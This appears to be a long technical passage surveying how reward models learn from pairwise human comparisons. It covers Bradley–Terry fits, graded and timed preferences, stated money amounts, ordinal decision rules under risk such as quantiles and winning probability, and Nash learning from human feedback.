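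It is a strong assumption that all comparisons are equally noisy. People can be almost unanimous about a difference that hardly matters to them, as in the earlier example of the typing error. If they rejected a spelling mistake 95% of the time, the assumption could make correcting it seem worth as much as correcting the dose. Stated amounts can distinguish the two cases, since the same person might pay $5 to correct the dose and five cents to correct the spelling.

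A wide range of stated amounts is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. The model specifies how often people make mistakes on a pair with a given difference in score, but allows that difference to be tiny for one pair and enormous for another. To test the model, researchers would need repeated choices on the same pairs so they could check whether the log-odds are proportional to willingness to pay across prompts. They can't do this with training data that has only one label per pair.

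Comparing the two kinds of reward model by their squared error can also be misleading, because Bradley–Terry scores are in units of log-odds. Suppose the true differences for three pairs are $10, $4 and $1, and a Bradley–Terry model gives 5, 2 and 0.5. Its total squared error is 29.25, though its exchange rates are perfect. Doubling all its scores would remove the error without changing which language model it favours. A fair comparison therefore requires multiplying the ordinal model's scores by the best-fitting factor before measuring the error.

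### Graded preferences

Annotators can also describe the strength of a preference in words. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether the better of two responses was slightly better, better or much better, and coded these grades as 1, 2 and 3. The extra question takes little extra effort once someone has read both responses, but consistent answers are harder to get. Three to five people judged most pairs, and their agreement was only 0.49 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Some of this increase was inevitable because they selected the grades for their similarity.

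They compared three losses. Let d be the chosen response's lead in score, m the grade and σ the logistic function:

- Regular: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss treats a grade as a number of units of score, so a "much better" response has to outscore the other response by two more units than a "slightly better" one does to get the same loss. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

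Scaling does not make the model's lead proportional to the grade. If everyone prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, whether the grade is 1 or 3. If people disagree, the grades affect the best-fitting lead only through the ratio between the two sides. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons. With equal grades, the best-fitting lead is log 3, or 1.10. If people who choose A call it much better (3) and people who choose B call it slightly better (1), the lead becomes log 9, or 2.20. Scaling mainly gives some pairs priority when the model cannot fit them all, which is also what an exchange rate is meant to do.

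The scaled loss did best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. It scored 92.7, while the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5. RewardBench tests only order, so the result shows that grades can help a model learn a ranking, but not that it has learned the right distances. When the researchers trained language models with DPO versions of the three losses, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of nearly three points. The original model had scored 55.7.

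Grades also need to mean the same thing across prompts and annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 graded comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. For general, scientific and coding prompts, the most common judgment was that one response was simply "better". For multilingual prompts, the overall grades clustered around a tie. The multilingual annotators came from a different company, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the other annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

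The choice of company cannot be the whole explanation, because the company behind the stronger judgments also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades again clustered around a tie. The company's instructions may have changed, or the prompts may really have differed. We cannot tell which from the grades, because nothing ensures that "much better" represents the same amount of value on a coding prompt as on a translation.

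### Response times and agreement

Other signs of strength require no extra question. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and annotators are more likely to agree when one response is much better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses such signals without assuming a formula for converting seconds or votes into value. It sorts comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to give the preferred response a larger lead in comparisons higher on the list. It can sort each annotator's comparisons separately, so that slow readers don't appear to have weak preferences.

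The method adds a reference item with a lead of 0 at the bottom of each list. For two comparisons whose winners lead by s₁ and s₂, the probability of the observed order is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If the leads are 1.7 and 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 42%. If the model swaps the two leads, the probability falls to 17%, so training favours giving the stronger preference the larger lead. With only one comparison in the list, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

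Sorting differences this way can provide an exchange rate, because the list can include comparisons from different prompts. If the dose comparison ranks above the poem comparison, the model learns that the difference in value is larger for the dose. This works only if the signal measures how much better one response is, rather than how easy the comparison is to judge.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on a dataset in which four people judged each pair. They measured the improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench 2 test.

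| Signal | Extra cost | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Almost none | An annotator decides faster when the difference is larger | Performed poorly |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | One more answer | An annotator uses "clear" for larger differences | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Agreement between annotators | Several people per pair | People agree more when the difference is larger | 3.0 points better |

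The annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between response speed and strength of preference. In simulations where response times did depend on the difference in value, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. It also estimated the sizes of the differences more accurately, which the researchers could check because they knew the true values.

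The most successful signal on real data was agreement, the frequency of each choice pooled across people. This is evidence that ordinary choices contain useful information when several people judge each pair. It gives little support to asking people directly how strong their preferences are. It also leaves open the problem that people can agree on which option is better when the difference matters little to them, as with a minor spelling mistake.

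### Noisy ratings

People may be bad at putting numbers on their preferences. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven online tasks, randomly assigning workers either to compare items or to give each one a number. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For two tasks without correct answers, they counted disagreements between workers instead.

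Direct comparisons were more accurate in six of the seven tasks. When workers judged the areas of circles, for example, the error rate was 6% for comparisons and 17% for numbers. The exception was rating advertising slogans, where the rates were 44% and 42%. Giving numbers also took between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long.

Comparisons sometimes recovered the magnitudes better too. The researchers estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time, and fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from numerical answers. Comparisons also did better for the pitch of sounds, and the two methods were about equal for counting spelling mistakes.

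Shah and colleagues prove that, for a given number of items, the squared error of both methods is inversely proportional to the number of answers. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each answer is, not on how many answers researchers collect. Numerical ratings with twice the standard deviation require four times as many answers to reach the same squared error.

This is a good reason to prefer comparisons when all the items are on one scale, such as cities judged by distance. It does not solve the problem of the dose and the poem. More answers can reduce the noise in stated amounts, but comparisons within each prompt can't reveal the exchange rate between the two prompts, even if they are noiseless and unlimited in number.

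### When finer grades make a ranking worse

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that a ranking can improve when it ignores how strongly people prefer one item to another. In their model, with enough data, counting each graded label only as a win or a loss makes fewer mistakes about which of two items people prefer than adding up the grades.

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and, whichever they choose, are equally likely to grade it 1 or 3. The win-or-loss labels average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, while the graded labels average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The graded average is smaller relative to its standard deviation, so a graded dataset needs about 26% more answers to be equally reliable.

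The grades in this example are pure noise, as they are in Xu and colleagues' general model, so discarding them can only help. The difference in value affects which item a person chooses, but once they have chosen, it has no effect on the grade. Someone who barely prefers A is as likely to call it much better as someone who strongly prefers it.

Real grades seem to contain more information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators also rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. When they called one response slightly better, the ratings most often differed by one point, while 93% of the strongest preferences went with a difference of three or four points. The same people gave both the grades and the ratings, so this shows that they were consistent but doesn't establish that they were right. It does contradict the idea that grades are unrelated to perceived differences.

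Xu and colleagues also tested their method on film ratings. For each pair of films, they predicted which other users would rate higher, either by adding up the differences in users' ratings or by counting how many users preferred each film. Counting was more accurate. But this test scores each prediction by how many users' preferences it matches, regardless of how strong those preferences are. If 60% of users slightly prefer one film and 40% strongly prefer the other, counting predicts the majority's choice, while the sum of the differences may favour the other film, which could still have the higher average value.

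Finer grades help under a different assumption. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the response, with "slightly better" meaning 75%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that percentage corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.10. A single graded label can then provide information that would otherwise require repeated choices. But the label still measures how many people would agree, so the spelling mistake causes the same problem.

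### Hypothetical money and unequal wealth

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators never had to pay the amounts they stated. People may be more generous with imaginary money, although the researchers cite evidence from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments are not very different. If everyone doubled every amount, it would do no harm, because only the unit would change. But if people exaggerate some improvements more than others, the exchange rate between them changes. For example, an annotator might feel obliged to name a large sum for medical accuracy but give an honest price for a better poem.

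Wealth also limits what people can offer. Someone with $1,000 cannot pay $1 million to avoid a fatally wrong dose, however much they want to. Quasi-linearity is plausible for payments of a few dollars, but much less so for payments that would take most of a person's savings. Willingness to pay could therefore understate how much worse the worst outcomes are than the others, which matters a lot when a small chance of disaster decides which lottery is best.

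Pooling several people's answers introduces another distortion. Suppose two annotators have the same preferences, but one is richer and states amounts ten times as large. Each annotator's exchange rates are correct, but if the two label different prompts, the model will give ten times as much weight to the richer one's prompts. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled their data to match the spread of differences in Bradley–Terry scores, but this multiplies every label by the same number, so the richer annotator's amounts would still be ten times as large.

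Giving everyone the same imaginary budget, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work, would reduce the effect of wealth. Researchers could also rescale each person's answers so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This would correct for the richer annotator's larger numbers, but it would also give someone who finds nearly all the responses equally good as much influence as someone who cares intensely about the differences.

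## The case for deciding under risk without magnitudes

Expected utility requires the distances between outcomes, which can be found from standard gambles, choice frequencies or stated amounts. To avoid measuring these distances, some decision theorists use other rules, which compare lotteries by only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities. The three main rules of this kind each violate at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

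### Stochastic dominance

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each threshold and more likely to reach at least one. The dominant lottery then has the higher expected utility, however far apart the outcomes are. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, call stochastic dominance the most common way to compare lotteries when we know only the order of the outcomes.

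If A is better than B and B is better than C, dominance cannot settle the choice between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Choosing B guarantees an outcome at least as good as B, which the gamble does not, but only the gamble can give A. Neither option therefore dominates for any p strictly between 0 and 1, even when p is 99.9%.

Dominance ranks a smaller share of lottery pairs as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose we draw two lotteries over n outcomes at random, with all combinations of probabilities equally likely. The differences between their probabilities add up to zero. If we arrange those differences in a circle, exactly one of the n starting points keeps the running total positive until the end. Each starting point is equally likely to be that one, so each lottery dominates the other with probability 1/n. Dominance therefore ranks two thirds of pairs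 when there are three outcomes, but only a fifth when there are ten. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers to a question, so dominance would rank very few pairs of lotteries drawn this way over its answers.

The rule gives up completeness and continuity, the latter because no gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. A defender can reply that the ranking leaves the missing comparisons open, so an adviser who knows only the ranking should rule out the dominated options and go no further. That is reasonable for an adviser, but a program that has to act needs another rule for choosing among the remaining options.

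### Quantile rules

A quantile rule judges a lottery by one of its outcomes. We go through the outcomes from worst to best, adding up their probabilities, and stop when the total reaches a chosen fraction τ. The outcome where we stop is the τ-quantile, and the rule picks the lottery whose τ-quantile is best. The τ-quantile is the median when τ is 0.5, the worst possible outcome when τ is 0, and the best possible outcome when τ is 1.

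A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has a median of A if p is above 0.5 and C if it is below. The rule therefore ranks the gamble above B in the first case and below B in the second. At exactly 0.5, the ranking depends on a convention. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) shows this with a similar example. The lower median of the coin toss is C and the upper median is A. The definition above uses the lower median, so B ranks higher.

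*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek 2010) gives five axioms for preferences that maximize a quantile. They concern acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, without stated probabilities. The ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Pivotal monotonicity requires every act to have a pivotal event, whose outcome alone determines how good the act is. The other outcomes can change without affecting this, as long as none of them crosses the pivotal outcome. Comparative probability requires that a person's judgment of which of two events is more likely not reverse when outcomes elsewhere change. Non-degeneracy rules out indifference between all acts. Event continuity requires that the states can be divided finely enough that small enough changes do not overturn certain strict preferences.

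Apart from a technical condition on the set of outcomes, a person satisfies these axioms if and only if they maximise the τ-quantile for some fixed τ. The axioms determine τ, and if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, they also determine the person's probabilities. The values of the outcomes remain ordinal. Rostek also cites Christopher Chambers's result that quantiles are essentially the only ordinal criteria that never go against stochastic dominance. This result applies to criteria that assign each lottery its own value, not to rules that only compare two lotteries.

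Programs can use quantiles to plan over many steps. Paul Weng formulated decision processes with ordinal rewards in 2011, and Gilbert and colleagues later showed how to find the plan with the best quantile when we can only rank complete sequences of events. Their algorithm picks a target outcome and finds the plan most likely to reach it. If that probability is high enough, the algorithm tries a better target. Otherwise, it tries a worse one. With 1,000 distinct outcomes, this takes about ten rounds. Each round averages only ones for reaching the target and zeros for missing it.

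The drawback of using a quantile is that it ignores how bad the tail is. A lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C has a median of A, so the median rule prefers it to getting B for certain, even if C is a catastrophe. Someone who maximises the median would pay nothing to insure against a 10% chance of losing their home, because the median outcome without insurance is no loss. The rule is also indifferent between two lotteries that both give B with probability 51%, even if one otherwise gives A and the other gives C. A tie-breaking rule can fix this last case, but not the first two.

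Quantile rules satisfy completeness and transitivity but violate continuity, since if A is better than B and B is better than C, the median of a gamble on A and C is never B. They also violate independence. By the median, B is better than a gamble with a 49% chance of A and a 51% chance of C, but this preference reverses when each option is replaced with a coin toss between it and A. The gamble's chance of A rises to 74.5%, so its median is A, while the other option gives A or B equally often and has a lower median of B.

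Choosing by the median outcome can lead a person to abandon their own plan. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. They have a 40% chance of getting A, and otherwise must choose between B and a gamble with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. Planning to gamble gives a 52% overall chance of A, so the median outcome is A and this plan looks better than planning to take B. But if they reach the choice, the gamble's median is C and B looks better. Gilbert and colleagues accept this and have the program stick to its original plan. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* instead describes preferences that stay consistent over time by taking a quantile at each step, discounting it and adding it to the current period's utility, but adding utilities makes their magnitudes matter again.

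Rostek defends quantiles for outcomes such as careers or exam grades, which have an order but no natural distances between them. An expected utility calculation for such outcomes would depend on whatever numbers someone assigned. Quantiles are also robust to extreme values, which are often the hardest to measure. But Rostek warns against using them where the spread of outcomes matters.

A cautious person could choose a lower τ. With τ = 0.01, the gamble is better than B only if its chance of A is above 99%. Expected utility gives the same threshold if B is worth 0.99 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The quantile rule applies this threshold to every outcome between C and A, whether nearly as good as A or barely better than C. Choosing τ therefore partly replaces choosing magnitudes, but it sets one number for all outcomes.

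### Choosing the likelier winner

Another rule is to choose the lottery more likely to give the better outcome if one outcome is drawn independently from each. Brandt and colleagues interpret this as choosing the lottery less likely to cause regret. The rule agrees with stochastic dominance wherever dominance ranks two lotteries, and it can compare every pair.

A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise beats B with probability p, so it is better than B if p is above 0.5 and worse if p is below 0.5. The coin toss between A and C ties with B. As with the median, it makes no difference how close B is to A or C.

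This rule can produce cycles. For example, suppose there are nine outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three-sided dice that each give one of three outcomes with equal probability.

| Die | Outcomes | Beats | Winning pairs out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X | 5 |

For example, X's 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, while its 9 beats all three of Y's outcomes. Each die beats the next with probability 5/9, so a person who follows the rule prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The ranking of the nine outcomes is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the person compares lotteries.

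The rule therefore violates transitivity. It also violates independence. Under the rule, X is better than Y, but if we replace each with a coin toss between it and Z, the option containing Y wins 51.4% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The rule still satisfies completeness and continuity.

The usual objection to cycles is the money pump. Someone who holds Z would pay a little to exchange it for Y, a little more to exchange Y for X, and more again to get Z back. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, reply that this works only if the person can never choose from all the options at once, including random mixtures of them. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some mixture is at least as good as everything else on offer. Here, that mixture picks each die with probability 1/3, and it ties with all three. Someone who holds it has no reason to trade before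 the die is picked, but if they then end up with X, they would still prefer Z.

Brandl and Brandt also give a positive argument, based on group decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, unless one person dictates the result, no method of combining people's rankings into a transitive group ranking can meet two modest conditions: the group respects unanimous preferences, and its preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and allow mixtures of options. They prove that, if people may rank the pure options in any way, a method that treats everyone equally can satisfy Arrow's conditions only when individuals compare mixtures by winning probability. This is a good reason to use the rule for voting, but a weaker reason for one person to use it when facing a gamble on a catastrophe.

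### Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use winning probabilities in a program that plays video games. They note that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search can be too cautious because it averages each move's results. In a game where the player must jump over deadly gaps, a few simulated deaths pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, so the program never advances.

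Their program stores the results for each move and estimates how often a random result from one move beats a random result from another, counting ties as half. A move's Borda score, named after a voting method, is its average winning probability against the other moves available:

B(a) = (1 / (n − 1)) × sum over the other moves b of P(a beats b)

where n is the number of moves. As in ordinary tree search, the program adds a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. Since each move gets a single number, the moves at any one position cannot form a cycle. But the scores depend on what else is available. Among the three dice, each has a Borda score of 0.5, while if we remove Z, X scores 5/9 and Y scores 4/9.

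The ordinal rule can be more cautious than averaging. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in the first version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give an example where one move has returned 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Averaging favours the first move, by 0.4 to 0.3, but the ordinal rule favours the second, steadier move because it wins two thirds of the pairwise comparisons.

They compared the program with four others on seven games, with budgets of 250 to 10,000 simulated steps per decision. The programs did not play each other. MixMax gives extra weight to the best result seen for each move, and preference-based search compares pairs of simulated games directly. YoloBot had won several competitions for such programs. The table shows the share of 40 games that each program won with the largest budget. All except YoloBot used the best of 36 settings for each game and budget.

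| Game | Ordinal | Ordinary | Preference-based | MixMax | YoloBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | 100% | 100% | 80% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| Surround | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aliens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chase | 87.5% | 80% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Boulderchase | 62.5% | 75% | 82.5% | 30% | 45% |
| Whackamole | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Zelda | 97.5% | 87.5% | 90% | 70% | 95% |

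Over all 28 combinations of game and budget, the ordinal program had an average rank of 1.6, against 2.5 for ordinary search, a statistically significant difference. But it won only slightly more games, 82% against 81%. Its win rate was higher in seven combinations, lower in six and the same in fifteen. Joppen and Fürnkranz broke ties by average score, and the ordinal program scored higher in all fifteen, which accounts for much of its lead in rank.

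Ordinary search also had to average somewhat arbitrary numbers. Joppen and Fürnkranz gave lost games values from 0 to 1/3, unfinished games values from 1/3 to 2/3, and won games values from 2/3 to 1. They acknowledge that other values would probably have improved ordinary search's results. The experiment therefore shows that order can be a better guide than poorly chosen magnitudes, but not that it is better than accurate ones.

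Using only the order of rewards also helps when rewards are noisy. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, added random errors to the scores in three of the games. Most events in these games change the score by one point. When the errors had a standard deviation of 10, ordinary search almost never won. The ordinal programs still won most of their games of Jaws, though they won fewer games of Zelda than without the errors.

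Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that their rule ranks a medical treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% above no treatment. They propose a version that first compares treatments only by how many patients die, discards those that are significantly worse, and then uses the full ranking. In a simulation with 500 patients, the lowest average number of deaths was 2.4 with this version, compared with 39.75 with the plain ordinal rule and 42.4 with averaging.

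However, averaging did badly because death counted as 0 on a scale where full health was 1 and a mild treatment gave 0.7. A risky treatment that gave full health to 80% of patients and killed 20% averaged 0.8. If death had counted as −1, the risky treatment would have averaged 0.6, and the mild treatment would have scored higher. The two-stage rule avoids choosing a number for death, but someone still has to decide that death is far worse than everything else.

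### Nash learning from human feedback

The same approach can compare whole language models, since a model is a lottery over answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. One language model's winning probability against another is the average of these estimates over prompts and over the answers that each model gives. Training looks for the model π that does best against its most dangerous rival π′:

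max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

One approach sets up a game in which two players each choose a model, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Without further constraints, the resulting model wins at least half the time against any rival. Developers don't have to score each answer or assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the approach still works when people's preferences form cycles.

Munos and colleagues describe a population with three equally large groups, whose combined preferences over three answers form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If the groups are 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium probabilities stay between 30% and 35%, but a model trained to maximise a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same answer. A small change in the size of the groups can change which answer it gives.

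In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the original model. During training, the model competes against a blend of itself and the original, and its reward for each answer is the estimated probability that the answer beats the blend's. In a test on summarising text, with another language model as judge, the best version beat a model trained on an ordinary reward 59.8% of the time. Other versions won between 15% and 56% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the test does not show that either approach is superior, partly because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality.

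Later work questions both the penalty and the goal. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, note that the penalty shifts the solution away from the equilibrium of the original game. They prove that another algorithm reaches that equilibrium without a penalty, provided the game has an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that preparing for the worst possible rival may be too pessimistic for a language model, which does not really face an opponent.

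Nash learning still uses some information about magnitudes, because it averages choice frequencies. If the two people from earlier, who put B at 0.7 and 0.3, choose with logistic noise and β = 4, the first would choose B over the result of the coin toss 59% of the time and the second 41%. The method can therefore be used to distinguish them without fitting a score. But a comparison can never count for more than one full win, so if people always prefer a decent answer to a harmful one, making the harmful answer ten times worse has no effect.

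The method also averages over people. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, a slight preference shared by 60% outweighs a strong preference held by the other 40%. It averages over prompts too, weighting each one only by how often it comes up. If users ask for medical doses and birthday poems equally often, a model that always wins on poems and always loses on doses ties with its rival, whether the person choosing between them is a pharmacist or a card writer.

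## What a Bradley-Terry model recovers from real comparison data

In theory, choice frequencies reveal how much better one answer is than another if people's errors follow a known curve and the data are unlimited. But developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to whatever comparisons they have, so the distances between the fitted scores can depend on who compared the answers, which pairs they saw and how the developers produced those pairs, as well as on how good the answers are.

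### When a Bradley–Terry score exists

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Rattana Pukdee, Nina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar start from the data instead of the model. Each record consists of a question, a winning answer and a losing answer. For any two answers that people compared, the records give the odds that one beats the other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry score fits these odds exactly if and only if there is a positive number h(y) for every answer y such that

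odds that y beats y′ = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair that people compared. The score is then log h(y).

Suppose A beats B in 90% of trials and B beats C in 60%, as before, but A beats C in only 80%, instead of the 93.1% that the model requires. No set of scores fits all three frequencies, but developers can still minimise the usual loss. Pukdee and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. KL divergence measures how badly one probability approximates another. Fitting is therefore a projection, which finds the frequencies closest to the observed ones that any set of scores could produce.

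These weights can change the distances greatly. The table shows B's fitted position for the same three frequencies, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

| Number of comparisons | B's position |
|---|---|
| The same for every pair | 0.088 |
| Ten times as many for A and C as for each other pair | 0.016 |
| Ten times as many for B and C as for each other pair | 0.194 |

People have the same preferences and make the same errors in all three rows. But if the scale applied to choices under risk, a gamble with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C would be better than B in the first two rows and worse in the third.

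More data would not solve this. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted frequencies were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when an exact score existed and 6.6 points when none did. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so looking at them would not reveal the problem.

### Scores that come from how developers made the pairs

A Bradley–Terry model can also fit perfectly for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgment. Developers can create comparisons by taking the winners from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the strong model gives answer y, and p₋(y) the probability that the weak one does. If the two models answer independently, a record in which y beats y′ has probability p₊(y) × p₋(y′), and the reverse has probability p₊(y′) × p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives

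odds that y beats y′ = [p₊(y) / p₋(y)] / [p₊(y′) / p₋(y′)]

This has the required form, so an exact score exists: the log density ratio, log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)). *RLVF* (2024) derives a score in the same way for a training method that generates its own pairs from two models.

Suppose a strong model gives a brilliant, decent or harmful answer with the probabilities in the first row, and developers pair it with one of two weak models.

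| Model | Brilliant (A) | Decent (B) | Harmful (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| First weak model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Second weak model | 10% | 30% | 60% |

With the first weak model, A, B and C score 1.10, 0 and −1.10, so B is halfway between C and A. With the second, they score 1.10, 0.69 and −1.79, so B is 0.86 of the way from C to A. The order is sensible in both cases, because the strong model gives better answers. But the distances depend on the two models, so replacing one of them moves B even though nobody has changed their mind about the answers.

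Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse. Whenever a Bradley–Terry score fits the frequencies exactly, two independent sources, one for winners and one for losers, could have produced the same frequencies. So a perfect fit is not evidence that the distances between scores come from people's values. They warn that the model may fit badly if developers write each winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are then far from independent.

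### Margin and connectivity

Even when an exact score exists, the amount of data needed to learn it depends partly on the margin, which is the gap in true score between two answers. Large margins make ranking easier because the model still puts two answers in the right order if the error in their estimated gap is smaller than the true gap.

Connectivity measures how tightly the comparisons tie the scores together. If each answer has its own score, and people compare A only with B and C only with D, we can raise the scores of C and D by the same amount without changing any prediction about the compared pairs. Connectivity is then zero, and no number of these comparisons would determine the gap between A and C. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error of the estimated gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

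Comparison data can make the order of items easier to learn while misrepresenting the distances between their scores. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores of 16 items with evenly spaced scores in the same order. The trained models then ranked the items more accurately, especially with few training comparisons. A developer who wants only a ranking might therefore benefit from distorting the distances.

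They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They used another reward model to determine which test answer was better.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
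| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety and have low connectivity to UltraFeedback's more general questions. This may explain why they did worse than SHP despite their larger margins. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margin and fairly high connectivity.

The margins look far too large to be log-odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 10 means winning 99.995% of comparisons, but these models misordered 18% to 26% of test pairs. A few very large margins could raise the average, and the test labels came from a different judge than the training labels. Still, the scores do not reliably predict choice frequencies on the test questions.

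### One label per pair

In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, as Sun and colleagues point out. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, has far more data for each score. The dataset that Sun and colleagues cite has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in about 26,000 on average.

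A reward model is trained without such a record for each answer. It turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns the score as a function of the embedding, so texts with similar embeddings get similar scores. The distances between scores therefore come from how often one kind of answer beats another across many pairs, since no single pair has a meaningful frequency.

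A dataset might contain 100 pairs, each with a short answer, a long answer and one label. In 80 pairs the answers differ only in length, and readers always prefer the short one. In the other 20 the long answer includes a vital warning, and readers always prefer it. A reward model that can detect only length will score short answers log 4, or about 1.39, higher than long ones, because short answers won 80% of the time. This gap reflects the proportions of the two kinds of pair, which the model cannot distinguish. It doesn't measure readers' uncertainty, since no reader made a mistake. A model that could also detect the warnings would fit every label, and the gaps between its scores would grow without limit.

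Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network eventually learns the right choice probabilities if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding. But the guarantee is weak for long embeddings. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound is proportional to

n^(−k/(k + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, and k is larger for smoother rewards. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, doubling the data lowers the bound by only about 0.3%. Learning may be much faster in practice, since the reward could depend on only a few features of the embedding.

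Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that having one label per pair helps explain why reward models work well. When developers collect several answers to a question and have exactly one person judge each possible pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by number of wins. An answer that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. With several labels per pair, neither result is guaranteed.

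This supports only the order in the recorded labels. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, a single randomly chosen person will prefer Y 40% of the time, and the fit will treat that one vote as the majority's view. The number of wins also gives no information about the distances between answers, because if three answers are ranked consistently, the middle one wins once however close it is to either of the others.

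### Answers that always win

When one answer always beats another, no finite lead in score fits the data best. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can easily happen by chance in small samples. It always happens when there is only one comparison. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of winning all of three comparisons and a 33% chance of winning all of five.

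Developers can keep the scores finite with regularisation, such as penalising large scores or stopping training early. Suppose they add c × d² to the average loss, where d is the lead. For a pair in which one answer always wins, the lead that minimises the total is 2.8 if c is 0.01, 4.7 if c is 0.001 and 6.6 if c is 0.0001. This lead depends only on c, so if people always prefer a correct dose to a fatal one, and always prefer a poem without a spelling mistake to the same poem with one, both improvements get the same lead.

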